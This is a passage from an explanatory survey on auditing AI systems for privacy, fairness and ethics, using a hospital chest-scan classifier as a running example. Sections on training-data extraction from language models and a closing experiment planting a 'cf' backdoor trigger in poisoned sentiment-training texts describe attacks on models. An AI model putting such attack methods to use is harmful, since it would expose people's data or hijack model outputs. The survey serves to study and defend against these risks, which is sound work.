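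Strong guarantees remain hard to test. In the experiments in *Detectability without Interference* (2026), every method returned a lower limit near zero for models trained with an ε of 1, and results varied widely from run to run. One-run audits can therefore detect badly broken privacy protection, but they cannot yet confirm that a strict ε is correct. The auditor also has to be involved before training starts. An auditor who arrives after the classifier is on sale can only attack it as it is or ask the company to retrain it.

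### Membership inference on language models

Researchers disagree about how well membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, work on large language models, which see most of their training text only once or a few times. Many published successes came from flawed tests. Researchers used texts from before a model's training cutoff as members (texts in the training data) and later texts as non-members, so an attack could score well by recognising newer topics. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, note that "blind" methods, which never query the model, can beat published attacks on such benchmarks.

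Hayes and colleagues avoided this problem by training more than 4,000 models themselves, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random samples of the same web text. LiRA did better than chance, but under typical training conditions its area under the curve was no higher than about 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. It was 0.70 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.55 for the largest. Repetition made the attack easier. Training a small model on half as much text, but going through it twice, raised the area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.74.

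In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested a model closer to those in real use. They repeated the last stage of the official training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and inserted one document chosen at random from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The original model, trained on the same data without these documents, served as a near-perfect reference. With this reference, the area under the curve was 0.767 for documents that appeared once in training, but at a false positive rate of 1% the basic attack identified only 3.8% of them. Refinements raised this to as much as 31%, but only with a separate threshold for each type of document.

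Attacks without a reference model stayed within 0.07 of chance on the same documents. An auditor who used only those attacks would have reported almost no leakage from a model that did leak. No outsider has a perfect reference, but a model trained by the same public recipe with the data in a different order worked nearly as well.

Evidence accumulates quickly across documents, and thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. A hospital that suspects a developer of using its archive is therefore much more likely to be able to show it than a single patient is, provided the hospital has similar documents that the developer never saw and a close reference model.

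### Extracting training data

In training-data extraction, an attacker gets a model to output text from its training data. This can do more harm than membership inference because the attacker does not need the record beforehand. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the success of the two attacks, so an auditor has to test for both.

A model that outputs someone's personal data may have guessed it rather than memorized it. For example, anyone could guess Jane Smith's email address from her name and her employer's web address. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 13 billion parameters on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. Given the text that came before an email address in its training data, the largest model completed the address about 1% of the time, usually when the prompt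 already contained most of it. Without such clues, the success rate was nearly zero. They conclude that earlier studies greatly overstated the risk.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) agree that many claims are too strong, but they defend extraction as evidence of memorisation when researchers also test the model on text it has never seen. They had OLMo 2 32B continue Wikipedia passages. It reproduced the next ten tokens (words or parts of words) exactly in 7.5% of passages from its training data, but also in 1.8% of newer passages it had not seen, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were not evidence of memorisation. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, which makes guessing a much less likely explanation.

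By the same kind of comparison, Llama 3.1 70B, a larger open model, had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. An attacker could realistically extract only 12.3% of the book, counting each passage that would almost certainly be obtained within 100,000 attempts. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered nearly complete books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 commercial model, and 70% to 77% of the first *Harry Potter* book from two other models. But most of their tests yielded 10% of a book or less.

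These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a bestseller probably appears in the training data many times, in whole or in quotation, while most people's phone numbers appear rarely. Repetition also mattered in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, where attacks began to succeed on most documents only after the model had been trained on them somewhere between four and eight times.

A hospital might fine-tune the language model that drafts its letters by training it further on a few thousand old ones. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) finds that such models reveal personal data, and that how often an item appears is a poor guide to whether it leaks, so it would be risky to assume that the hospital's data are safe because each item is rare. A failed extraction would not prove the data safe either, since Cooper and colleagues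 stress that a model can memorise text that a given method does not extract. To test for memorisation, an auditor could add letters about invented patients to the training set, keep similar ones out, and compare how readily the model completes each kind.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not cover anonymous information, so a developer has an incentive to claim that its model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) rejects any general rule that models trained on personal data are anonymous. A model built to reproduce someone's voice from recordings, for example, is never anonymous. Regulators must assess other models case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is "insignificantly" likely that someone could extract personal data from the model directly or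 obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The standard applies to every person, so a low average success rate is not enough. The patient with the rare tumour matters as much as any of the other 9,999. However, the EDPB gives no number for "insignificant" and does not say what ε would meet the standard. An attack with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 1% seems hard to call insignificant, but regulators could reasonably disagree about one with a TPR of 1.2% and the same FPR.

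The EDPB lists evidence that regulators may consider, including how the developer chose and filtered its data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how it tested the model against membership inference, extraction and reconstruction of training records. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. A public model may need tougher testing than one that only a company's employees can use. If the developer's documents do not show that its measures worked, the regulator may find the developer in breach of its duty to demonstrate compliance.

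Whether a model leaks personal data also affects the legal consequences if the company obtained its training scans unlawfully. If the classifier retains personal data, regulators should consider whether the hospital properly checked where the data came from before using the classifier. If the classifier is anonymous, the EDPB holds that the earlier breach should not make its later use unlawful. The company would still have broken the law during training, and the GDPR would still apply to new patients' scans that the hospital feeds into the classifier.

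### The audit checklist

The EDPB also commissioned a checklist for auditors, which does not necessarily reflect its official position. In *Checklist for AI Auditing*, submitted in January 2023, Galdon Clavell tells inspectors to look for evidence of where the training data came from, what the legal grounds were for using them at each stage, and why the developer needed any sensitive data. They should also check for time limits on storage, measures to reduce the amount of personal data, and procedures for detecting leaks and unauthorised access. Each question refers to an article of the GDPR, and every audit should end in a public report.

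The checklist covers lawfulness and security well, but has much less on leakage from the model. Its questions cover whether the developer has analysed the risk of re-identification, where necessary, and whether the system can withstand an attack, but they do not mention membership inference or differential privacy. An inspector could answer every question about the chest-scan classifier without running any attacks on it. *Auditing AI systems in practice*, a course chapter hosted on a European Union website, partly fills this gap with 86 "threat cards", including some on inference attacks and model inversion, which tries to reconstruct training data from a model. An auditor can use the cards to identify attacks to consider, but still has to choose a method strong enough for a failed attack to be meaningful evidence of privacy.

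## Auditing fairness and ethics

A fairness audit of the chest-scan classifier mostly measures how differently it performs for patient groups A and B. An ethics-based audit asks whether the hospital should use such a classifier in this way, or at all, who answers for its mistakes, and how a patient can contest its decisions. A fairness auditor mainly needs counts of correct and incorrect outputs, while an ethics auditor reads policies and meeting minutes and interviews the people who made the decisions. The two kinds of audit overlap when someone has to choose a fairness measure, because several reasonable measures exist and a classifier usually can't satisfy them all.

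### Three measures of group fairness

Group fairness requires a chosen statistic to be about equal across groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines several such statistics for tools that American courts use. Three of them apply to the scan classifier as follows:

- Demographic parity means that the classifier flags the same share of scans in each group: Pr(flag | A) = Pr(flag | B).
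- Equal error rates mean that it makes both kinds of mistake equally often in each group. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of routine scans that it wrongly flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of urgent scans that it flags. The miss rate is 1 − TPR.
- Equal predictive value means that a flag is equally likely to be correct in each group. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged scans that are really urgent, or Pr(urgent | flag).

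An auditor can check demographic parity without knowing which scans were urgent. The measure suits decisions such as hiring, where the law may call for employers to accept people from each group at similar rates. A 2020 article by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, describes a looser American version, the 80% rule, under which no group's acceptance rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools relies on a similar comparison. Demographic parity makes less sense for chest scans. If one group has a higher rate of collapsed lungs, a classifier that flags both groups equally often must be missing some cases or raising false alarms.

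All three measures are hard to estimate for small groups. If the auditor has 300 urgent scans from group B and the classifier misses 20% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. For a subgroup with 30 urgent scans, such as older women in group B, the margin is about 14 points, so the audit could easily overlook a serious difference.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova shows that the error rates and the predictive value depend on one another through the base rate *p*, the share of scans in a group that are really urgent. Among *N* scans, *pN* are urgent and the classifier flags *pN* × TPR of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* routine scans gives the false-positive rate:

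FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 scans from each group. Half of group A's scans are urgent, perhaps because its patients are older, compared with only a fifth of group B's. The PPV and TPR are both 0.8 in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
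| Urgent scans | 500 | 200 |
| Urgent scans flagged | 400 (TPR 80%) | 160 (TPR 80%) |
| Routine scans flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 400 of 500 (PPV 80%) | 160 of 200 (PPV 80%) |
| Share of routine scans flagged | 100 of 500 (FPR 20%) | 40 of 800 (FPR 5%) |

The classifier catches urgent cases equally well in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. But a patient with nothing urgent is four times as likely to get a false alarm in group A as in group B. The classifier also fails demographic parity, since it flags 50% of scans in group A and 20% in group B.

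The software company could raise group B's false-positive rate to 20% and still catch 80% of urgent scans. But then only half the flags in group B would be correct, and radiologists might learn to take them less seriously. Or it could lower group A's false-positive rate to 5% and keep the PPV at 80%, but the classifier would then miss 400 of group A's 500 urgent scans. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the classifier makes no false alarms.

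An auditor can calculate every measure, but somebody has to decide which one the classifier must satisfy. In the hospital, a missed urgent scan usually does far more harm than a false alarm, which is a good reason to insist on equal miss rates and tolerate unequal false-positive rates. In a court, a false alarm can keep someone in jail, so unequal false-positive rates are much harder to accept. The choice depends on who is harmed by each error and how much that harm should count, which is an ethical question. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, regard the choice between incompatible definitions as fundamentally political.

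### The COMPAS audit

The dispute over COMPAS, the tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, centered on this choice. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes an audit that journalists carried out without the developer's help. They used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 random cases and estimated that just under 4% of the matches were wrong.

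COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. ProPublica counted anything above 4 as higher risk, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its main comparison used the 7,214 people with at least two years of follow-up.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend but rated higher risk (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended but rated low risk (miss rate) | 28% | 48% |
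| Rated higher risk and did reoffend (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, its developer, replied that an auditor should compare predictive values, which were about equal.

Chouldechova shows that both sides had calculated correctly and that no adjustment of the tool could have satisfied both. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had achieved the same PPV and TPR for White defendants as for Black defendants, the identity would still give false-positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 27% for White defendants. The actual rates were 45% and 23%, so most of the gap follows from the different base rates.

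This explanation doesn't make the gap harmless. Suppose a judge detains everyone rated higher risk for 100 days longer than everyone else. Chouldechova's analysis of such policies implies that Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend on average 21 days longer in custody than White defendants who would not reoffend. Someone could reasonably call this unjust while accepting every number in Northpointe's reply. If the court instead used the scores to offer help, such as a place in a treatment programme, a false positive would be closer to a benefit, and people might object to the same numbers for a different reason.

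The audit also contained an error. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the way ProPublica built its dataset had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The correction hardly affects the false-positive and miss rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands. But it changes the predictive values, so anyone who defends the tool with predictive values from the same data has to recalculate them. Other researchers could find the mistake because ProPublica had published its data.

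### An algorithm that predicted costs

An audit can also use a suitable statistic but apply it to the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. Optum sold the program, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*.

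The researchers had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers compared each score with the patient's health in the following year, using diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings.

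At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. To estimate the effect on selection, the team simulated a fairer rule that replaced the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

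The program didn't use race as an input. Its developer had trained it to predict next year's medical costs, assuming that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they faced more barriers to getting care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill they were.

An auditor who checked the program only against its own target, cost, would have passed it. In the top 5% of scores, care for Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and care for White patients $34,059, so a given score meant roughly the same cost in both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the fault because they had the program's inputs, outputs and training objective, and independent records of patients' health. They could have shown a disparity with queries alone, but would have had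 to guess at its cause.

To test the explanation, they trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Doctors' judgement had corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had ignored doctors' choices and enrolled people at random within each band of scores.

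The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At the same risk scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the White patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The audit led to a specific remedy, but this reduction comes from an experiment and doesn't show how many patients later received better care.

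The same weakness affects the COMPAS audit. ProPublica and Northpointe both measured reoffending by arrests, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that recorded crime partly reflects how closely the police watch different groups. If officers arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and none of the three measures would reveal it. If the radiologists whose findings trained the scan classifier overlooked collapsed lungs more often in group B, the classifier could match their findings perfectly, pass every fairness test based on them, and repeat their mistakes. An auditor would need more reliable diagnoses for at least a sample of scans, drawn from sources such as a second panel of radiologists or the patients' later outcomes.

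### Fairness audits of medical language models

When the text given to a language model states a patient's race or sex, an auditor can change that detail alone and see whether the advice changes. This counterfactual test requires only black-box access. It also avoids the problem of differing base rates between groups, because the auditor compares two versions of the same case.

In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 705 dental X-rays in March 2026. They gave each image to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash under 12 conditions. Ten conditions paired one of five race or ethnicity labels with one of two sex labels. Of the other two, one gave both fields as "Not stated" and the other left them out. Everything else was identical, including the patient's age of 42, the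 private insurance and the complaint of pain on chewing. They made 25,380 separate requests, each for a diagnosis, a treatment plan and ratings such as urgency and prognosis.

All three models changed some recommendations when the labels changed, but the average shifts were small, all less than 6% of one step on a rating scale. On a five-point scale from monitoring to surgery, GPT-5.4 recommended treatment 0.052 points more invasive for patients labelled Hispanic than for those labelled "Not stated", equivalent to moving one patient in 19 up by one step. Gemini's recommendations for Black patients rose by 0.026 points. Claude showed the widest range of effects, with race affecting its ratings of invasiveness, prognosis and confidence.

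The models disagreed with one another so much that a dentist's choice of model would change a patient's diagnosis more than any racial label would. On a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, pairs of models scored between 0.009 and 0.159 on the diagnosis. An auditor who reported only "small differences between groups" would have missed this more alarming disagreement between models. The researchers did not check which diagnoses were right, so they describe the differences between groups as sensitivity to demographic cues, not clinical bias.

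Other audits have found larger effects. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a test that gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for others, with the clinical details held constant. The difference from the dental study may come from the labels, the type of case or the newer models, but the two designs differ too much to tell.

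*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) surveys similar tests in emergency triage, where staff decide who needs care first. Swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. One audit compared changes in decisions with patients' later outcomes and found harmful shifts linked to homelessness, age and psychiatric history, but none linked to race, language or insurance. The same paper notes that most audits query commercial models through online services whose versions can change without notice, so their results may not be repeatable. Saravi and colleagues recorded the exact version for each request.

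The hospital could use this method on the language model that drafts its letters, but not on the scan classifier, which receives only an image and has no label to swap. Kusner and Loftus warn that testing a system by changing a name or label can underestimate discrimination. A patient's background also influences which symptoms a doctor wrote down and how early the patient sought help, and swapping one word doesn't change either.

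### What an ethics-based audit examines

In an ethics-based audit, the auditor checks whether an organisation's conduct is consistent with stated principles, including in matters the law leaves open. Mökander and Floridi distinguish code audits from functionality audits, which examine the reasons behind a system's decisions, and impact audits, which examine the effects of its outputs. They want the auditor to be independent of the auditee's daily management, to keep auditing as the system changes, and to consider the available alternatives. For the hospital, that means comparing the classifier with both an unsorted queue and hiring another radiologist.

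An ethics-based audit can conclude that nobody should build the system. Kusner and Loftus give the example of predictive policing. More accurate crime forecasts would leave many of the ethical concerns about how officers treat a neighbourhood unresolved, and could hide the need for deeper changes. Even if a fairness audit of such a program found equal error rates, an ethics-based audit could still advise against using it.

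An ethics-based audit of the chest-scan classifier could go like this:

1. The hospital and the auditor agree on principles, such as fairness and accountability, and turn each into something checkable. "Accountable" might become "a named doctor reviews every missed urgent scan within a week".
2. They decide which systems and departments the audit covers.
3. The auditor reads policies, contracts and records of decisions, and interviews managers, radiologists and patients.
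4. The auditor follows a few real cases from start to finish, including a complaint.
5. The auditor reports where practice departs from the principles, and returns later to see what has changed.

The fourth step tests whether people can contest a decision. The European Union's ethics guidelines, as quoted by Verma and colleagues, call for "adequate and accessible redress". A complaints form is not enough if patients don't know that a classifier put them in the ordinary queue. The auditor could choose ten patients whose urgent scans the classifier missed and find out how many learned of the mistake, whom they could ask about it, and whether anyone had the authority to put it right.

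### AstraZeneca's audit

In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) studied one such audit at AstraZeneca, a drug company with more than 76,000 employees. The company published five ethical principles for data and AI in November 2020, and a year later an outside firm it had commissioned audited how well it was following them. The researchers observed the company for 12 months, attended meetings and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, which Mökander and Floridi acknowledge as a possible source of bias.

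The auditors examined the company's overall governance and then a selection of AI projects in depth. They interviewed decision-makers and reviewed documents, but did not inspect code, data or outputs. Even so, the audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours. One employee was surprised that it dealt only with assumptions and documentation, and couldn't see what it had to do with AI.

Most of the difficulties were organisational. AstraZeneca struggled to decide what counted as AI, since a narrow definition could leave risks unexamined and a broad one would add paperwork to routine statistics. It settled on a list of examples, which excluded an ordinary statistical test during data analysis but included an automated test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial. The company had no complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on its business units to identify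 projects for the in-depth reviews. That is a serious weakness, because a unit could leave out a project it wanted to hide.

The company's divisions also understood risk differently. Research staff thought of harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. Some employees had not heard of the document explaining the principles, although the company had spent a year introducing them.

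The principles called for robust, inclusive datasets, but neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see the data behind systems bought from suppliers. One participant had asked for a partner's training data without success. The hospital would face the same problem with the software company, and would do best to write the auditor's access to the data into the purchase contract. A company that applies strict requirements only to systems it builds itself also gives its staff a reason to move sensitive projects to suppliers.

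Perhaps the clearest benefit of the audit was that, as it approached, managers discussed the principles with their teams and set up procedures they had lacked. The auditors learned more from open questions and follow-ups than from fixed lists of questions. But Mökander and Floridi studied how the company carried out the audit, not whether any AI system treated people better afterwards. They conclude that an audit of processes can verify claims about how a company manages quality, but not how a constantly changing system affects people over time.

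### Z-Inspection in health care

Z-Inspection, a method that Roberto Zicari and colleagues published in 2021, starts from one system in use instead of a company's procedures. In the first of its three phases, the team agrees on the scope, checks its members for conflicts of interest and settles what access it will have. In the assessment phase, doctors, engineers, lawyers, philosophers and others write scenarios of how people use the system, look for ethical tensions in them, and match the tensions to the European Union's requirements for trustworthy AI. In the last phase, they discuss the tensions with the people responsible and recommend what to do.

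The team applied the method to a program in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects signs of cardiac arrest. The program had recognised more cardiac arrests in recorded calls than dispatchers had, but in a randomised trial its alerts did not significantly improve dispatchers' recognition. An accuracy test alone would have missed this problem because it arises when dispatchers use the program. A dispatcher has seconds to decide whether to believe an unexplained alert, and may later have to answer for the decision.

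Such a review needs many specialists for a single system, so a hospital with dozens of AI products could not review each one this way. It also relies on the team's judgement, so a different team might identify different tensions. It improves on the AstraZeneca audit by examining a particular system and the people around it.

### Auditing without an agreed standard

Critics object that ethics cannot be audited, because an audit needs criteria, people disagree about what is right, and justice cannot be measured the way a miss rate can. Mökander and Floridi include both the lack of consensus on ethical principles and conflicts between values in their own list of 16 constraints on ethics-based auditing.

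They reply that the auditor does not have to settle these disagreements. The auditor must ensure that the auditee has asked the right questions, and show which values its system embodies. An audit can test whether the auditee gave reasons for its choices, recorded them and acted on them, and two auditors with opposite moral views could agree on the answers. In the hospital, the auditor can check whether anyone wrote down why equal miss rates mattered more than equal false-positive rates, whether patients from group B had a say, and what the hospital did when group B's miss rate rose above the agreed limit.

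This reply refutes the claim that no ethics audit is possible, but such an audit can show only that an organisation keeps its promises, not that those promises are good enough. A hospital could carefully record a bad reason and act on it consistently, or adopt principles so vague that it could hardly breach them. AstraZeneca's auditors used principles that the company had written for itself. Publishing the reasons helps because patients and other outsiders can dispute them, and the law can set minimum standards. Neither helps if nobody has the power to act on the findings. Mökander and Floridi warn that inequalities of power can prevent corrections even after an audit has revealed a flaw.

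### Effects outside the audit

Abeba Birhane and colleagues surveyed AI audits in 2024 and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. They also argued that audits miss some effects on society. Audits usually examine one system or organisation, but some harms arise from many systems together or build up slowly.

If 200 hospitals buy the same chest-scan classifier, each hospital's audit might find an acceptable miss rate in both groups. But if the classifier consistently misses one rare disease, a patient who has it cannot get an independent second opinion at any of the other hospitals, because they all use the same classifier. Over ten years, young radiologists who mostly read scans in the order the classifier suggests may become worse at spotting urgent cases themselves. Health authorities may also train fewer radiologists because the queue seems to be under control.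 Researchers could study these effects by following hospitals and staff for years, but an auditor with 14 weeks and one hospital's records could not.

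## How the aspects affect one another

Harm can come through any of the five aspects, so each needs auditing. Auditors must also examine them together, because a change that improves one can make another worse. Researchers have documented many side effects of such changes, though their size varies a lot and a few are beneficial.

### Privacy training and unequal accuracy

DP-SGD clips each record's gradient and then adds noise. Suppose the clipping limit is 1. A typical scan from group A has a gradient of length 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. A scan from group B, which the classifier has rarely seen and still gets wrong, has a gradient of length 4, which clipping reduces to 1. The group B scan would have moved the weights eight times as far as the group A scan, but after clipping it moves them only twice as far. A network learns difficult cases through large gradients, so clipping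 slows learning most on the cases the network handles worst.

Noise makes this worse. The program adds the same amount to every batch, and a rare group may supply only two or three of a batch's gradients, so the noise can easily obscure them.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured the effect on handwritten digits. They cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits unchanged. An ordinary network recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. A network trained with DP-SGD at an ε of about 6 recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient had a length of 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for the common digits. Clipping the gradients without adding noise gave 93% on the 8s, so most of the loss appeared only when the researchers combined clipping with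 noise.

*Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) measures this kind of harm by the accuracy each group loses when the developer adds privacy, and by the difference between those losses. Here the 8s lost 20 percentage points and the 2s lost one, a difference of 19. Overall accuracy would hardly show the 8s' loss. If 8s were as rare in use as in the training data, where they made up less than 1% of the images, their loss would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

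The same researchers trained a network to classify faces by gender, using 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. Again, DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for the smaller group. But group size was not the only factor. In a collection of wildlife photographs, reptiles were fairly rare, yet the private network still recognised them well. An auditor therefore can't use group B's share of the training data to predict how much DP-SGD would harm that group.

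The software company also cannot simply repeat the rare group's records or give them extra weight, which is the usual remedy. DP-SGD's privacy calculation depends on a fixed limit on each record's influence, and extra weight breaks that limit.

### Defences against attack and leaks from the model

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer throughout a small region around each training example. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) explain in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* why this can harm privacy. The developer wants robustness on all inputs but can train for it only on the training data, so each training record has more influence on the network. Membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a record was in the training data, exploit the gap between a network's accuracy on training data and on new data. One robust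 network classified 99% of its training images correctly but only 87% of new ones, compared with 100% and 95% for an undefended network.

Song and his co-authors tested six defences against adversarial examples, three of which came with provable guarantees. All six made membership inference easier, meaning that an attacker could more accurately guess whether a given example was in the training data. The researchers measured the attacker's advantage, which is twice the amount by which the share of correct guesses exceeds one half. Compared with undefended networks, the defences multiplied this advantage by up to 4.5 on a set of faces, 3.5 on small colour photographs and 2 on pictures of clothing. For example, an attacker who guessed correctly 55% of the time against an undefended network would have an advantage of 10%. Multiplying that by 4.5 would give 45%, which corresponds to guessing correctly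 72.5% of the time.

Two of the attacks were new and exploited how robust networks respond to altered images. They were more accurate than the conventional attack, so a privacy auditor who doesn't know that the company used adversarial training could choose a test that is too weak.

In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (July 2026), Torp, Smith and Breuer found a similar conflict for a different kind of leak. They studied face-recognition networks defended against model inversion, which here means reconstructing the faces of people in the training data. The better a defence hid the faces, the easier the network was to fool with altered images. Each percentage-point drop in reconstruction came with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of accuracy under attack, depending on how much the attacker could alter an image.

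The researchers explain this by suggesting that photographs contain patterns that people can't see but that help to identify a person. If a network relies on these patterns, an attacker has little from which to rebuild a recognisable face, but tiny changes to the image can disrupt the patterns. To test this, the researchers reversed adversarial training so that a network would depend more on the invisible patterns. The share of successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%. This is better evidence of cause than the correlation alone, but it comes only from face recognition, and the main defences they compared did not include DP-SGD.

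### The rise from 19% to 95%

DP-SGD can also make a network less robust. Cresswell gives an example in which DP-SGD raised the success rate of membership inference from 19% to 95%. If that were right, a method designed to prevent membership inference would have made it far easier.

The figures come from *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021), where they are success rates for adversarial examples, so they are not evidence about membership inference. The paper uses a boundary attack, which starts from an image that the network gets wrong and moves it towards the original while keeping the answer wrong. Within a set distance of the original, the attack fooled an ordinary digit classifier on 19.1% of images and a private one on 95.3%. Cresswell's general point about privacy and robustness still holds.

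The 95.3% is also an extreme case, from one of three networks that the researchers trained with settings chosen to show a particular fault. With milder settings (less noise and tighter clipping), the attack succeeded on 21.6% of images, hardly more than without privacy. When the researchers doubled the allowed distance, the mild settings reduced the attack's success rate from 83.2% to 70.9%. On a network with a different structure, however, even the mild settings raised the success rate at the shorter distance from 27.5% to 38.5%.

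Gradient masking, a fault that can make a network look more robust than it is, matters more to an auditor than the headline figure. In some networks trained with DP-SGD, which protects the privacy of training data, most gradients were zero and the rest were extremely large, so an attack that follows the gradients could not find a useful way to alter an image. Against one of these networks, such an attack stopped improving after about ten steps, but the boundary attack, which needs only the network's answers, fooled the network on 98.3% of images. A robustness auditor who knows that the company used DP-SGD should therefore include an attack that does not rely on gradients.

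### Fairness, explanations and sensitive records

Adversarial training tends to widen differences in accuracy between classes. Cresswell lists several proposed causes, including that some classes are harder to tell apart than others. For example, a small collapsed lung may look almost like a healthy one. Adversarial training requires the classifier to give the same answer for every slightly altered version of a healthy scan, but some of those versions may look just like a real scan with a small collapse. Conversely, training that favours a neglected group can move the boundary between "urgent" and "routine" closer to the training scans, so that a smaller alteration changes the answer. Cresswell gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

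Explanations that are less faithful for some groups can make a fair classifier unfair in use. Suppose the classifier makes equally many mistakes in groups A and B, but its explanations are faithful only for A. Radiologists who check the regions highlighted by the explanations will then catch more of its mistakes in group A, so the hospital treats the two groups unequally even though the classifier passed its fairness test. To detect this, an auditor would have to measure errors in the radiologists' final decisions for each group.

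An explanation can also leak information about the training data. The simple model that LIME fits around a scan can differ depending on whether the scan was in that data, which gives an attacker another clue.

The most basic conflict is that checking for fairness can put privacy at risk. Comparing miss rates for groups A and B requires knowing which patients belong to which group. That may mean collecting their race or another sensitive characteristic, which someone could then steal or misuse. Training for fairness can also make a network memorise more about the records of a small group. According to Cresswell, such training can improve protection against standard membership inference but weaken it against attacks that take group membership into account. In that case, an auditor who ran only the standard attack would report that privacy had improved and miss the increased risk from the other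 attacks.

### Attempts to map the interactions

Cresswell's review finds that improving either aspect can harm the other in all ten pairs of its five aspects, and concludes that such conflicts are pervasive. Because the review covers only harmful interactions, it cannot show how often a fix helps another aspect instead, and one example per direction is little evidence of how large the typical effect is. Still, it shows that a developer who fixes one aspect cannot safely leave any of the other four unchecked.

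*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for measuring how a defence against one risk affects others. In one experiment, DP-SGD weakened a backdoor attack, which it was not designed to do. In a backdoor attack, someone plants training records that teach a model to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears. The researchers inserted the trigger "cf" into some of the 67,349 texts used to train a language model to recognise positive and negative opinions. With 67 poisoned texts, the trigger worked 98.9% of the time. DP-SGD with an ε of 1 cut this to 2.0% but lowered accuracy by about six points.

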